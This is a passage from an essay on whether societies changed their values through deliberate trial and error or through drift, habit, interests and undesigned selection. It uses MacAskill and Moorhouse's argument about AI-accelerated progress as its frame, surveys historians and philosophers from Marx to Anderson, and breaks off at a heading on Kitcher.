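# Whether societies ever adapted their values by deliberate trial and error

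## What the question is and why it matters for advanced AI

Value adaptation is change in what a society approves, forbids or prizes after its circumstances or options change. Over the last two or three centuries, many countries came to condemn slavery, let wives own property and accept divorce. People often describe these changes as lessons that society learned, but whether anything like learning took place is disputed. The dispute now matters in practice because a prominent warning about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the idea that societies learn by trial and error and that this takes time.

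### The speed argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They warn that people would then face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing, by their estimate of March 2025, by a factor of 25 or more a year. Once AI research effort catches up with human effort, the total grows at roughly the pace of AI. Even allowing for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, they think a century of progress within a decade is more likely than not. Human thought and conversation would not speed up to match, and many political institutions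 run on fixed schedules, so by default there would be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

To illustrate this, they compress the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project then starts about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which really took thirteen days, lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if his side had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

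The unevenness of the speed-up matters more than the tenfold figure. If every process sped up equally, history would follow the same path, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a speed-up in one place amounts to a slow-down in another. He added that technology itself would advance unevenly. Mathematics might progress quickly, while an ideal trial of how diet early in life affects lifespan would still take seventy years. He expects progress to be too fast, but he does not claim that faster progress is worse overall.

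The speed argument, in the form used below, is the claim that advanced AI would create options faster than societies can learn to judge them.

### From institutions to values

MacAskill and Moorhouse write mainly about governments, treaties and regulators, and only secondarily about values. They expect "institutional learning via trial and error on the timescale of human lifetimes" to be too slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a "pacing problem", in which digital technology already develops faster than the regulation and social norms that govern it. The paper also raises the possibility that competition would erode parts of life worth keeping, and that someone could use AI to design ideologies so contagious that they overwhelm the processes that normally correct errors. Societies might also have to decide quickly what they owe to digital minds, meaning AI systems that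 may themselves matter morally.

Extending this to a general claim about values requires further argument. When a city tries a new bus timetable, everybody knows roughly what a good result would be, and the city can count passengers. When a society comes to accept divorce, it also changes how it weighs the harms of divorce, so the standard for judging the change shifts too. A society that can learn about timetables therefore might not be able to learn about values.

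The thought experiment is slightly awkward on this point, because its list of the century's developments includes feminism, decolonisation and animal rights, as well as fascism and Maoism, and the first version speeds all of these up tenfold along with the technology. That may be realistic. If changes in values mostly follow changes in technology and the economy, then faster technology would also speed up changes in values, and nothing would obviously lag behind.

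Extending the speed argument to values therefore requires at least two further premises. The first is that living under norms once helped societies get rid of bad ones. The second is that this took time that AI cannot shorten. The first premise is harder to accept. The second seems fairly plausible, because a norm about raising children, like the diet trial, shows its full results only when the children have grown up.

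### The skeptic's objection

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that in a fairly strong sense humanity "has never controlled its own future". Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation can really choose the future as long as competition or random drift stays strong.

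In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi discusses the spread of farming. Because farmers got more food from a given piece of land than foragers did, they could support more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced.

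The economist Robin Hanson applies the same kind of thinking to values. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's view as being that values have changed dramatically over time, mainly through competition, accident and economic, social or technological change, and that rational reflection has played only a small part. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that values typically change when a fight between factions ends, and the winners then celebrate and explain why everyone should be happy with the result.

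None of these writers puts the objection in quite the form that the speed argument calls for. Assembled from their remarks, it looks like this:

1. Applied to values, the speed argument describes a loss only if societies used to adapt their values mainly through a careful process of learning.
2. Past value adaptation was mostly drift, habituation and interest-driven change.
3. Drift, habituation and interest-driven change are not careful processes of learning.
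4. So societies did not adapt their values mainly through a careful process of learning (from 2 and 3).
5. So, applied to values, the speed argument describes no loss. There was no careful process for AI to outrun, and there is none to preserve (from 1 and 4).

The argument is valid, so someone who wants to keep the warning has to reject one of the first three premises. Premise 2 is the skeptical view itself. Its two main rivals are the view that societies learned from experiments and the view that useful customs spread without anyone planning them. Most of the dispute is about this premise and concerns history.

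Premise 1 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The word "mainly" leaves room for some learning, and even a small amount could matter a great deal if it happened to affect the worst norms. One person who replied to Garfinkel also pointed out that humanity could lose the *potential* to control its future without ever having exercised that control. Garfinkel thinks an AI transition could turn out much worse by present values than farming did by the values of foragers, but he objects to describing that as a loss of control.

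Hanson goes further in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, arguing that people should accept digital minds changing their values in roughly the ways, and to roughly the degree, that humans would have without them, even if the changes happen sooner. On this view, speed alone is no objection. Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts Hanson asking Katja Grace, an AI researcher, whether the fear is about how fast values will change or about a different kind of change. Grace asks in return whether human values have really changed that much. Hanson says they have, and lists gender, family, work and religion among his examples. A defender of the speed argument has to explain why speed matters even when the kind of change stays the same, and the natural answer is that it affects whether anyone can catch mistakes.

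### Three questions to keep apart

People on both sides tend to run the following questions together:

- Was past value adaptation deliberate?
- Did it correct errors?
- Would AI remove whatever did the correcting?

A "no" to the first question leaves the other two open. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example, though they don't present it as one. They note that the practical demands of survival have historically put some limit on how many egregious falsehoods people believe, since such beliefs tend to harm the believer. This check works without anyone planning it. They also think it could weaken as beliefs matter less for survival. If they are right, AI could remove something that had kept values from going badly wrong, even if skeptics are correct that nobody ever steered values on purpose.

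Assadi thinks rapid change can also disable competition, another unplanned check. Competition takes time to spread the institutions that suit a given level of technology, and when technology changes quickly, conditions change again before it has finished. He thinks recent history already fits this pattern. Hanson, by contrast, expects poverty, disease and war to weed out the less successful cultures of digital minds, much as they did among humans several centuries ago. He reasons that people could make digital minds faster than the economy grows, which would push their wages down to subsistence and expose them to these pressures.

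Not every such check corrects errors, though. Competition spread farming, which left the early farmers worse fed. A practice can help a group win territory for a very long time without being good for its members.

A deliberate process doesn't always correct errors either. A board might review and vote on a rule every year but hear only from the people who profit from it.

### The terms, with an office as the example

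Suppose people in an office once expected neckties, and ten years later nobody there does. This is a very small case of value adaptation, because what they approve of has changed. The change could have happened in several ways.

- Deliberate trial and error means trying an arrangement, observing its results, judging them and revising the arrangement because of that judgment. The office suspends the rule for three months, asks staff and clients how it went, and abolishes the rule because of what they say.
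- Drift is change in values that comes from chance in who copies whom, whatever the merits of the values copied. New recruits happen to sit near two colleagues who never wear ties, and dress like them. With a different seating plan they would have picked up the opposite habit.
- Habituation is growing acceptance of a practice because it has become familiar or common. Fridays without ties make bare collars look ordinary, and after a while nobody minds them on a Monday.
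- Interest-driven change is change in values that happens because some group gains from it and can bring it about. The senior partners find ties uncomfortable, and they write the rules.
- Undesigned selection is the spread of customs that help people or groups to succeed, without anyone having planned or understood the benefit. Relaxed offices keep their staff longer and grow while strict ones shrink, and nobody connects this with ties.
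- An experiment in living, in John Stuart Mill's phrase, is a way of life or social arrangement whose worth people test by living under it. One branch goes without ties for a year while the other branches watch.
- Error correction is any process, planned or not, that makes people more likely to abandon harmful norms than harmless ones. A dress rule that makes staff faint in August goes sooner than a rule about the colour of folders.

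Other writers use two of these terms differently. Hanson's "cultural drift" seems broader than drift as defined here, because he says that celebrating activists contributes to it, and activists do not choose their causes by chance. Assadi uses "digital error correction" to mean exact copying, which he suggests AI systems might use to preserve a set of values indefinitely. This is nearly the opposite of the sense above, because exact copying would preserve a harmful norm as faithfully as a good one.

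### A test for deliberate trial and error

A visitor who sees only that the ties have gone cannot tell which of these things happened. To tell, the visitor would have to find out how the change came about. A historical change in values counts as deliberate trial and error to the extent that:

1. people tried an arrangement;
2. someone observed the results;
3. the people it affected got a hearing;
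4. someone able to revise the arrangement judged the results;
5. that judgment changed the norm.

The first two parts are easy to satisfy, since almost any new practice is loosely a trial and people do notice things. The third goes slightly beyond the bare definition of deliberate trial and error, but it belongs in the test because people who live under an arrangement know results that nobody else knows. Anyone who judges the arrangement without hearing from them is not judging how it actually works. The fourth excludes cases where everyone can see that a custom does harm but nobody has the power to change it.

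The fifth part is the hardest to establish. An inquiry may report a year before a reform without influencing it. If, as Hanson suggests, the winners of a dispute over values would say afterwards that experience had proved them right whether or not it had, their claim is weak evidence. Letters, minutes and reports written before the outcome should count for more.

Few cases will clearly pass or fail as a whole, so it is more informative to say which parts a case fails. The spread of farming passes the first part and perhaps the second, but it fails the fourth and fifth because no one could judge farming on behalf of humanity and then keep it or give it up.

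All five parts concern how a norm changed, not whether the new norm was better than the old one. Two historians who disagree about whether easier divorce improved society can still agree on whether a legislature passed a trial law, took evidence from divorced people and amended the law in response.

Carlsmith discusses a different test, which is whether the ancient Greeks would, on reflection, be glad that they did not make later values more Greek. A traditional answer is yes, because Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why. Hanson's account leaves little room for that answer, and Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. Historians could not settle this question from archives, but they can often use archives to establish whether anyone held an inquiry and what came of it.

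The question still depends partly on moral theory. Carlsmith notes in passing that it may not be entirely an empirical matter which kinds of change in values people endorse as rational. Choosing these five parts also involves a view about what learning is, and answering the question about error correction requires some account of harm. A minimal account is probably enough for most historical cases, since people with very different moral theories agree that hunger, injury and early death are bad. A society could satisfy all five parts and still adopt a terrible norm if the people doing the judging judged badly.

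## The skeptical view that values followed interests, habit and chance

Premise 2 of the skeptic's argument is true only if values can change a great deal without anybody learning from results. Interests and chance could each cause such change. Habit mostly works alongside them, because people tend to defend a norm they are used to, whatever introduced it. Estimates of how strong this effect is depend partly on experiments on habituation.

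### How interests could set values

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the best-known version of the claim that values follow interests in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of 1845–46. They argued that the class that controls a society's material production also controls the means of producing ideas, so its ideas become the ruling ones. Their example was that honour and loyalty were the leading ideas while the aristocracy dominated, and that freedom and equality replaced them under the bourgeoisie, the class that owned businesses and capital.

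Nobody has to lie for this to work. A landowner can sincerely believe that his tenants owe him deference and appoint a clergyman who believes it too, while tenants who disagree have no pulpit. Marx and Engels added that any class trying to replace the rulers has to present its own interest as everyone's. If they were right, high-minded arguments would accompany a change in values whether or not the arguments caused it.

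The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, makes a similar point without the theory of class. He writes that powerful people have often taught a duty to respect hierarchy, and that ambitious politicians have encouraged contempt for some group in order to profit from the conflict. People with opposite interests have sometimes spread opposite morals. On his account, the side with more social and political influence wins.

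Friedrich Nietzsche told nearly the reverse of Marx and Engels's story in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). In his account, nobles first used "good" for people like themselves and "bad" for the low and common. The people they dominated could not beat them by force. Out of resentment, and led by priests, they came to call the nobles' pride and strength evil and their own humility good, and these values won. Nietzsche also warned against inferring a practice's origin from its present use. Punishment, for instance, has served so many purposes that none of them reveals why it began. A norm that works well today may likewise have arisen for unrelated reasons.

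Together, these accounts make explanation by interests look a little too easy, since it can be applied whether the values of the strong or those of the weak prevail. Anyone who explains a change this way ought to show who stood to gain and how they had the power to bring it about, using evidence other than the fact that they won. Historians attempt this when they study who gained from particular reforms.

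In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris claims that a society's way of getting energy broadly determines its values, so that each age gets the thought it needs. Foragers live in small bands and own little, and they tend to disapprove of inequality. In his view, farming works best with landlords, rulers and a strict division of labour between the sexes, and farming peoples came to think all of these proper. Economies that run on fossil fuels do better with mobile, educated workers, including women in paid jobs, and people who live in them have come to see inequality of rank and sex as wrong.

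In Morris's account, values serve the needs of a whole way of life rather than those of a class, and competition between societies does much to determine which values survive. Morris therefore partly agrees with those who think useful customs spread without anyone planning them. His account still supports the skeptical view, because peoples whose values suited farming could do better than others without any farmers having compared hierarchy with equality and found that hierarchy worked better.

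The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects in a reply included in the book. She distinguishes the values people actually hold from the values they ought to hold, and points out that anyone who holds a value takes it to be one they ought to hold. A peasant who thought deference was right only because farming required it would not really value deference, and the value could hardly serve the purpose Morris gives it. This seems correct about what it is like to value something, but it is less damaging to Morris's history, since people are often mistaken about what caused their beliefs. Someone who accepted his theory, however, would still have to decide which values to hold, and the theory would not settle that.

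### How chance could set values

Drift can change customs without benefiting anybody. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, describe the simplest model of it, which biologists first developed for genes. A population has a fixed number of members, each with one variant of some custom. At each step, new members replace all the old ones. Each newcomer either copies a randomly chosen member from the previous step or, with a small probability, invents a new variant. The model is "neutral", meaning no variant has any advantage. People copy a common variant more often only because there are more people to copy it from.

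If nobody invents anything, a norm's chances are easy to work out. Suppose 10 percent of people hold it.

1. Each newcomer has a 10 percent chance of copying one of those people, so the norm's expected share at the next step is again 10 percent.
2. The same is true at every later step, so the expected share stays at 10 percent even though the actual share wanders up and down.
3. A norm that nobody holds cannot come back. The wandering therefore stops only when everyone holds the same norm, at which point this norm's share is either 100 percent or zero.
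4. For the expected share still to be 10 percent at that point, the norm must end up at 100 percent one time in ten.

Under this calculation, a norm's chance of taking over equals its present share, whatever the norm requires. A ban on torture that 10 percent of people support has a 10 percent chance of taking over, and so does a rule requiring torture that has the same support.

The calculation leaves out how long this takes. Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, illustrate drift with a bag of ten marbles, each a different colour. Someone draws two, throws one away, and puts the other back with a duplicate. Eventually every marble is the same colour. Under this rule that takes 81 draws on average, not the few replacements they claim, and for a hundred marbles it takes 9,801. If each draw stands for one person copying another, each person copies about eight times in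 a group of ten, about 98 times in a group of a hundred, and about a million times in a population of a million. Starting from a 10 percent minority instead of all different colours lowers the number of copies per person, but that number still grows in proportion to the population.

Random copying could therefore change a village's norms fairly quickly, but not a large country's, unless most people in the country copy the same few people. Perhaps they do. A skeptic who explains national changes over a century or two by drift needs something like this to be true.

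Bentley and colleagues compared the model, with innovation included, to data on American first names, decorations on pots from early farming settlements in western Germany, and patent citations. Random copying produces a few hugely popular variants and many rare ones. On a graph with logarithmic scales, their frequencies fall close to a straight line, which is steeper when there are more people or more innovation. A census sample of 6.3 million Americans contained 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's. From the ratio of those numbers, the model predicts that the slope for women's names should exceed the slope for men's by 0.13. In separate records of babies' names, the difference was 0.14. Patent citations fitted the model less well, perhaps because patent offices make applicants cite relevant earlier inventions.

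The pottery result has not entirely held up. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral copying did not adequately describe changes in pottery decoration in early Neolithic Central Europe. Names and pots also differ from slavery because a potter has little at stake in choosing one pattern over another, whereas people who suffer under a norm have a reason to oppose it. These studies make drift a reasonable starting hypothesis for parts of culture, but they give no direct evidence that moral norms drifted.

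Individuals may choose carefully even if the population as a whole fits the random-copying model well. Lansing and Cox point out that parents do choose names, yet the totals for the whole population look no different from chance, presumably because the parents' reasons differ enough to cancel out. In the same way, millions of people could think hard about divorce while their society's values drift at random, provided that their reasons don't tend to favor the same view. Lansing and Cox also warn that the test can miss a weak advantage, so data that fit random copying do not prove that every variant was equally attractive.

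### The objection that societies moved the same way

The main objection to drift is that changes in values seem to have had a common direction. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that nearly all societies have become more liberal, meaning that they increasingly recognise people as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half were when Huemer wrote. Murder rates in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He finds the same direction in attitudes to war, torture, execution, colonial rule, racial segregation and votes for women.

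Huemer argues that these changes in values could not be a "random walk" because they fit together as parts of one moral outlook, have kept the same direction for centuries, and have reached almost every society.

Societies drifting independently would rarely all move in the same direction. If ten societies each start evenly split on some question, each has a one-in-two chance of drifting towards, say, abolishing torture. The probability that all ten do so is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. If a shared move in either direction would have seemed equally striking, the probability is 1 in 512.

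Assuming an even split at the start overstates the odds that drift would spread the liberal norm, since many of the norms Huemer has in mind began as minority views. If 10 percent of people in each society supported the norm at the start, it would take over all ten societies once in ten billion tries, and this calculation covers only one issue.

Both calculations assume that the societies are independent, but real societies copy one another. This is Jeroen Hopster's main reply to Huemer in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019). The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Countries negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together through the United Nations. The issues are connected too. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and to racism grew together, and campaigners for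 racial and for sexual equality both appealed to rights.

Copying makes it much more likely that all ten societies will move a given way by chance. If nine of them follow the tenth, the chance is one in two. If they form three blocs, with copying inside each bloc but not between them, it is one in eight. Nobody knows how many independent trials the last few centuries contain, so the figure of one in 1,024 illustrates Huemer's objection but does not measure its strength.

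This gives only limited support to the idea of drift. Hopster says societies have influenced each other partly through force, soft power and negotiation, and copying under such pressure reflects interests rather than chance. He also allows that the influence of one social cause on another explains why they moved together but not why they moved in a liberal direction. He explains the direction by factors that many societies shared, such as growing wealth, industry and the experience of two world wars. He cites the historical work of Nigel Pleasants, who argued that campaigns against slavery succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative.

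One could instead question the trend. Hopster doesn't dismiss it, but he thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests and partly the product of selective attention and a Western point of view. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that moral opinion varies less around the world now than it did thousands of years ago, so opinions may have changed without converging. The post also argues that rising wealth fits the changes better than slow moral discovery does.

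Huemer's own explanation is that liberal values are correct and that people have slowly come to recognise this. In each generation, a few people are somewhat less biased than their neighbours and can recognise some of the flaws in accepted norms. John Locke, for example, defended toleration of other religions but not of atheists. Once later generations had accepted toleration among believers, others could extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they argue better and hold more influential positions.

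Even if Huemer is right, that doesn't show that societies learned by trial and error, because his reformers work by reflection and need not try an arrangement and watch what happens. Someone can also reject his view without being a skeptic about learning. Hopster denies that there are moral truths independent of human minds, yet he gives a large role to lessons from history, including what Europeans concluded from Nazi rule, and to people's efforts to treat like cases alike.

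### Self-interest and empathy as the cause of the trend

Cofnas accepts the trend and tries to explain it without appealing to moral truth. He thinks early human groups resembled those of chimpanzees, in which one male dominates the rest by force. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, on his account, the other men banded together to stop anyone from ruling them. His main evidence is that among the nomadic foragers anthropologists have observed, no adult man will take direct orders from another, and the group shares the meat of large animals. Foragers thus had fairly liberal norms among themselves, at least among the men, but they seldom extended these norms to neighbouring peoples, with whom they were often at war.

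Farming then brought hierarchy back. Many thousands of people cannot keep watch on a bully the way a few dozen can, and Cofnas argues that large populations stop functioning without leaders. Large, well-organised farming societies went on to destroy or absorb smaller ones. Most people in them still disliked being abused for their rulers' benefit. They often put up with it because rulers had armies, but they resisted when they saw an opportunity. When majorities gained political power, they tended to make society more liberal, at least in how it treated them.

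The spread of power to more people is enough to explain, without coincidence, why values in different countries moved in a common direction. Hardly anyone in any country wants to be robbed or beaten. If more people gain power in many countries, norms against robbing and beating them should spread too, even if the countries never hear of one another.

Some of Huemer's evidence may not reflect a change in values. Cofnas notes that the murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody would claim that Americans now disapprove of murder more strongly. They became better at preventing something they already hated. He says much the same about war. Foragers who want peace may still attack first because they cannot trust their neighbours to keep a truce, and a government that can punish both sides removes that reason to attack.

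Cofnas uses empathy and imitation between oppressed groups to explain why societies began to protect people outside the majority, which the majority's self-interest does not explain. People empathise with those they know well, which made some slaveholders uneasy about slavery and many men responsive to women's demands. The success of one group also encourages the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.

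Cofnas thinks self-interest explains such cases better than moral insight does. If the American revolutionaries had discovered that everyone is equal, it is odd that they left out the people they enslaved. The French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man and then, in 1793, banned women's political clubs. In each case a group seems to have claimed what it wanted for itself, and those it left out then claimed the same.

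As governments got better at keeping order, violence fell, and people saw less cruelty and became more sensitive to it. Medieval Europeans watched executioners burn criminals alive. Later generations watched hangings, then officials moved the hangings behind closed doors, and eventually many countries gave up the death penalty. People lost their tolerance for things they rarely saw, which is roughly habituation in reverse. Cofnas argues that peace strengthens empathy, which leads to more liberal norms and so to more peace.

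The self-interest of majorities explains the spread of democracy well. It explains the abolition of slavery less well in countries where most people were free and had little to gain from abolition. It cannot explain growing concern about animals, who cannot campaign for themselves, so the explanation there depends mostly on empathy. Cofnas admits that the link from peace to empathy to liberalism is difficult to test directly. He bases it on two general findings in psychology, that repeated exposure to something dulls people's reaction to it and that outside threats make people more hostile to outsiders.

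Relying on empathy also takes Cofnas some distance from the skeptical view, since a change that happens because free people find out how much slaves suffer is not drift, habituation or interest-driven change. Cofnas mentions the novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and the drawings of conditions on slave ships that abolitionists handed out. People learned about the results of slavery from both, which is the second part of the test for deliberate trial and error. He argues that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and so gives no reason to believe in objective moral truths. Even if he is right, people may still have revised a norm because they learned about its effects.

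### Whether following interests could mean getting morality right

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (2021), Marcus Arvan accepts Cofnas's history but disputes what follows from it. He agrees that it defeats Huemer's argument for robust moral realism, the view that moral truths are a special kind of fact that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. If self-interest and empathy are enough to explain the trend, such facts add nothing to the explanation. But Arvan defends another kind of realism, on which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends, including ends that come from sympathy for others. If morality is enlightened self-interest in this sense, a process that follows people's long-run interests also follows moral truth.

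This helps only if liberal norms serve the long-run interests of nearly everyone, including oppressors. Arvan argues that oppressed people tend to revolt or organise, which makes oppression burdensome for the oppressors. He also draws on the philosopher David Gauthier, who holds that rational people competing for scarce goods do best by keeping to a bargain that others could freely accept, and that people will freely accept only a fair one. Arvan's own theory starts from how little people know about their future. Violating norms against acts such as theft and murder often ends in disaster for the violator, so he thinks prudent people will avoid the risk.

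The weak point in Arvan's argument is the phrase "long run". He concedes that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems for their whole lives, so he is talking about interests over generations. But a slaveholder has little selfish reason to worry about a revolt that will come after his death. Cofnas says much less about the interests of oppressors than Arvan's reading suggests.

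Arvan also considers the objection that only his philosophical arguments support his conclusion and that the history merely fits them. He answers that theories gain support when their predictions come true, and that the different theories of enlightened self-interest predict particular routes to liberal values, which researchers could check. His answer seems fair but limited. Checking the routes might show that Gauthier's theory describes history better than Arvan's, but it could not show that the result deserves to be called moral truth, because someone who agreed with Cofnas could accept the same route without calling its result moral truth.

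Cofnas and Arvan mostly agree about how values changed. Many people wanted better treatment, some of them became strong enough to get it, and others came to sympathise with them. If oppression tends to provoke resistance that ends it, this process could be a form of error correction, though one that needs no trial or inquiry.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues more generally that moral views can converge through causes other than reasoning, so a realist has to show separately that they converged for the right reasons. If many societies changed in the same direction, that is evidence against pure drift, though how strong it is depends on how independently the societies and issues moved. It is not evidence against an explanation based on interests, because majorities who dislike abuse would push many societies the same way, just as Huemer's clear-sighted reformers would.

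## The opposing view that societies learned from experiments in living

Pragmatists, who judge ideas by what happens when people act on them, think people discover which norms are worth keeping by trying them out. Huemer's reformers and Cofnas's majorities, by contrast, do not need to try an arrangement and see how it works.

### Mill's experiments and Dewey's hypotheses

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, as long as they don't injure others, because practice would show what each was worth. He thought custom was worth consulting as a record of what experience had taught other people, but that their experience might have been too narrow, or they might have misread it. Even a custom based on a correct reading, he argued, might not suit someone with a different character or circumstances.

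In chapter 2 Mill added that people cannot correct their mistakes by experience alone, because they have to discuss what it means. For example, an unmarried couple who live together and are miserable may blame either the arrangement or the neighbours who shun them.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes Mill's proposal as an experimental method for moral improvement. But Mill was recommending the method, and he didn't think most societies had used it. He complained that custom ruled most of the world and held back improvement.

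The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, finds an experiment in Mill's own life. His father educated him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that only its amount matters. At twenty Mill became depressed and realised that achieving every reform he was working for would not make him happy. Poetry helped him recover, and he concluded that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Anderson takes this as evidence against Bentham's theory. But it is only one case, Mill was judging an experiment on himself, and overwork might explain his depression equally well. He could also give up the theory without anyone's permission, but people can seldom do that with a norm that binds a whole society.

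The American philosopher John Dewey extended the idea to moral principles in general. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he compared a moral law to a law of physics. People use each as a guide to how to respond under certain conditions, and they should revise it if acting on it turns out badly. On his account people mostly act from habit until a habit causes trouble. They then try to identify the problem, imagine how the alternatives would go, act on one, and compare what happens with what they expected. A parent might punish a child severely for lying and find that the child only gets better at lying. The parent might then try a milder punishment, or start to wonder whether the real aim was obedience.

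Anderson and White (2019) point out that Dewey applied this test in practice as well as in his writing. He campaigned to free American higher education from church control and to combine a broad liberal education with the German model of the research university.

Dewey's approach offers an answer to the earlier worry that a change in values also changes the standard for judging it. People can revise any standard without revising all of them at once. For example, they can judge a new divorce law by its effect on children's health while their views about marriage are still changing. This works well for small changes. After a large one, people who grew up under the new norm may call the change a success only because they acquired values that favor it.

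### Anderson's argument about power and protest

Anderson's later work tries to explain why societies often fail to learn in the way Dewey hoped. She thinks the right principles for living together are ones that everybody could accept, and that what people can accept is partly a matter of fact. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, and her related work on slavery make roughly the following argument:

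1. People with unaccountable power over others tend to mistake what suits them for what is right.
2. Moral argument alone usually fails to remove this bias, because they apply the same bias when they assess the argument.
3. Protest by the people under their power makes the claims of those people hard to ignore.
4. Living under different arrangements shows what the arrangements do to people, including things that nobody predicted.
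5. So societies are more likely to correct biased norms when they combine protest with lived trials, and when the people affected help to interpret the results.

Her main example of bias is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher who opposed slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, yet proposed to keep most people born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, he imagined that people freed at once would form vengeful mobs, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. His applying the same principle so differently suggests bias, but bias may not explain all of the difference, because ending slavery meant overturning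 a whole plantation economy and giving women the vote did not.

The second step rests mostly on the American debate over slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, but slavery's defenders disputed how it applied. A slaveholder could accept the rule and reply that it required him to be a kind master. Many white abolitionists also shared racist and biblical assumptions with their opponents, so making everyone's beliefs consistent did not clearly favour abolition. Piety did not reliably turn people against slavery either. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts Anderson's example of John Newton, a deeply religious English slave trader who had no scruples about his work. He came to regard it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

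Anderson uses "protest" to mean a wide range of actions, including strikes, boycotts, disobedience and escape. These can inform people as well as put pressure on them. Slaveholders wrote that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Yet, as she told the Prindle Institute for Ethics, slaves kept escaping north while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This is excellent evidence against the slaveholders' claim, and accepting it doesn't require any particular moral theory.

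Black people's participation also corrected the views of their white allies. Tam summarises Anderson's point that white abolitionists tended to treat slavery as a problem of cruelty and to respond with pity. Black abolitionists instead demanded full political and legal rights, and black soldiers' military service undermined the claim that black people were unfit for freedom. Anderson compares these corrective practices to the double-blind trials that doctors use to guard against wishful thinking. Such practices don't guarantee that a conclusion is true, but they justify more confidence in it.

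Protest can also succeed without informing anybody. Anderson says that when television showed the violence against civil rights protesters, Northern businesses became embarrassed and pressed the Southern branches of department stores to desegregate because segregation was bad for business, so their interests drove the change. The size of a movement doesn't show whether it corrects bias, since white Southerners also organised in large numbers to keep segregation. Anderson can reply that protest corrects bias when it comes from people with less power, because the existing rules leave out their experiences. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether the powerful learned from those experiences or merely gave in.

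### How far Anderson's cases generalise

Anderson concludes from the American case that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires (quoted in Tam). One country's struggle over one institution can't support a claim that broad. If resistance by the oppressed were always necessary, there would be no laws protecting animals or small children. A weaker claim, that such resistance often helps, is much easier to defend.

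In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) looks at more societies, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Ending slavery left open who would set working hours, who would own land and what a worker could refuse to do, so each society had to try out some system of free labour. She argues that freed people's resistance to the terms they were offered helped shape others' understanding of freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs. In every case, she says, their participation led to more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have produced.

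Her account of these trials shows why the people affected need to interpret the results as well as supply them. Many freed people grew food for their own families, spent time at home and refused to work long hours. White observers called this laziness and took it as evidence that emancipation had gone badly. To the freed people, being able to make those choices was a large part of freedom. Both sides saw the same behaviour, so more observation wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

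The wider comparison makes it less likely that Anderson has mistaken a peculiarity of American history for a general pattern. Slavery ended in Haiti through revolution, in Jamaica through an act of the British Parliament, and in the United States through civil war. But these societies had much in common, and people in each knew something about the others, so they are not fully independent cases. Bargaining power is also a rival explanation, since planters who needed workers might have conceded better terms without learning anything about freedom or the people they had enslaved. The comparison is therefore better evidence that participation mattered than that it mattered because people learned from it.

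Tam accepts that power distorts moral judgment but thinks Anderson's account doesn't fit the British campaign against the slave trade well. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly, and Tam attributes the campaign's success largely to appeals to national honour. She also argues that many Britons may already have thought the trade wrong while going along with it because everyone else did. If so, they didn't need an experiment to learn that it was wrong, and only became more willing to act on what they already believed.

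### Kitcher's long series of experiments

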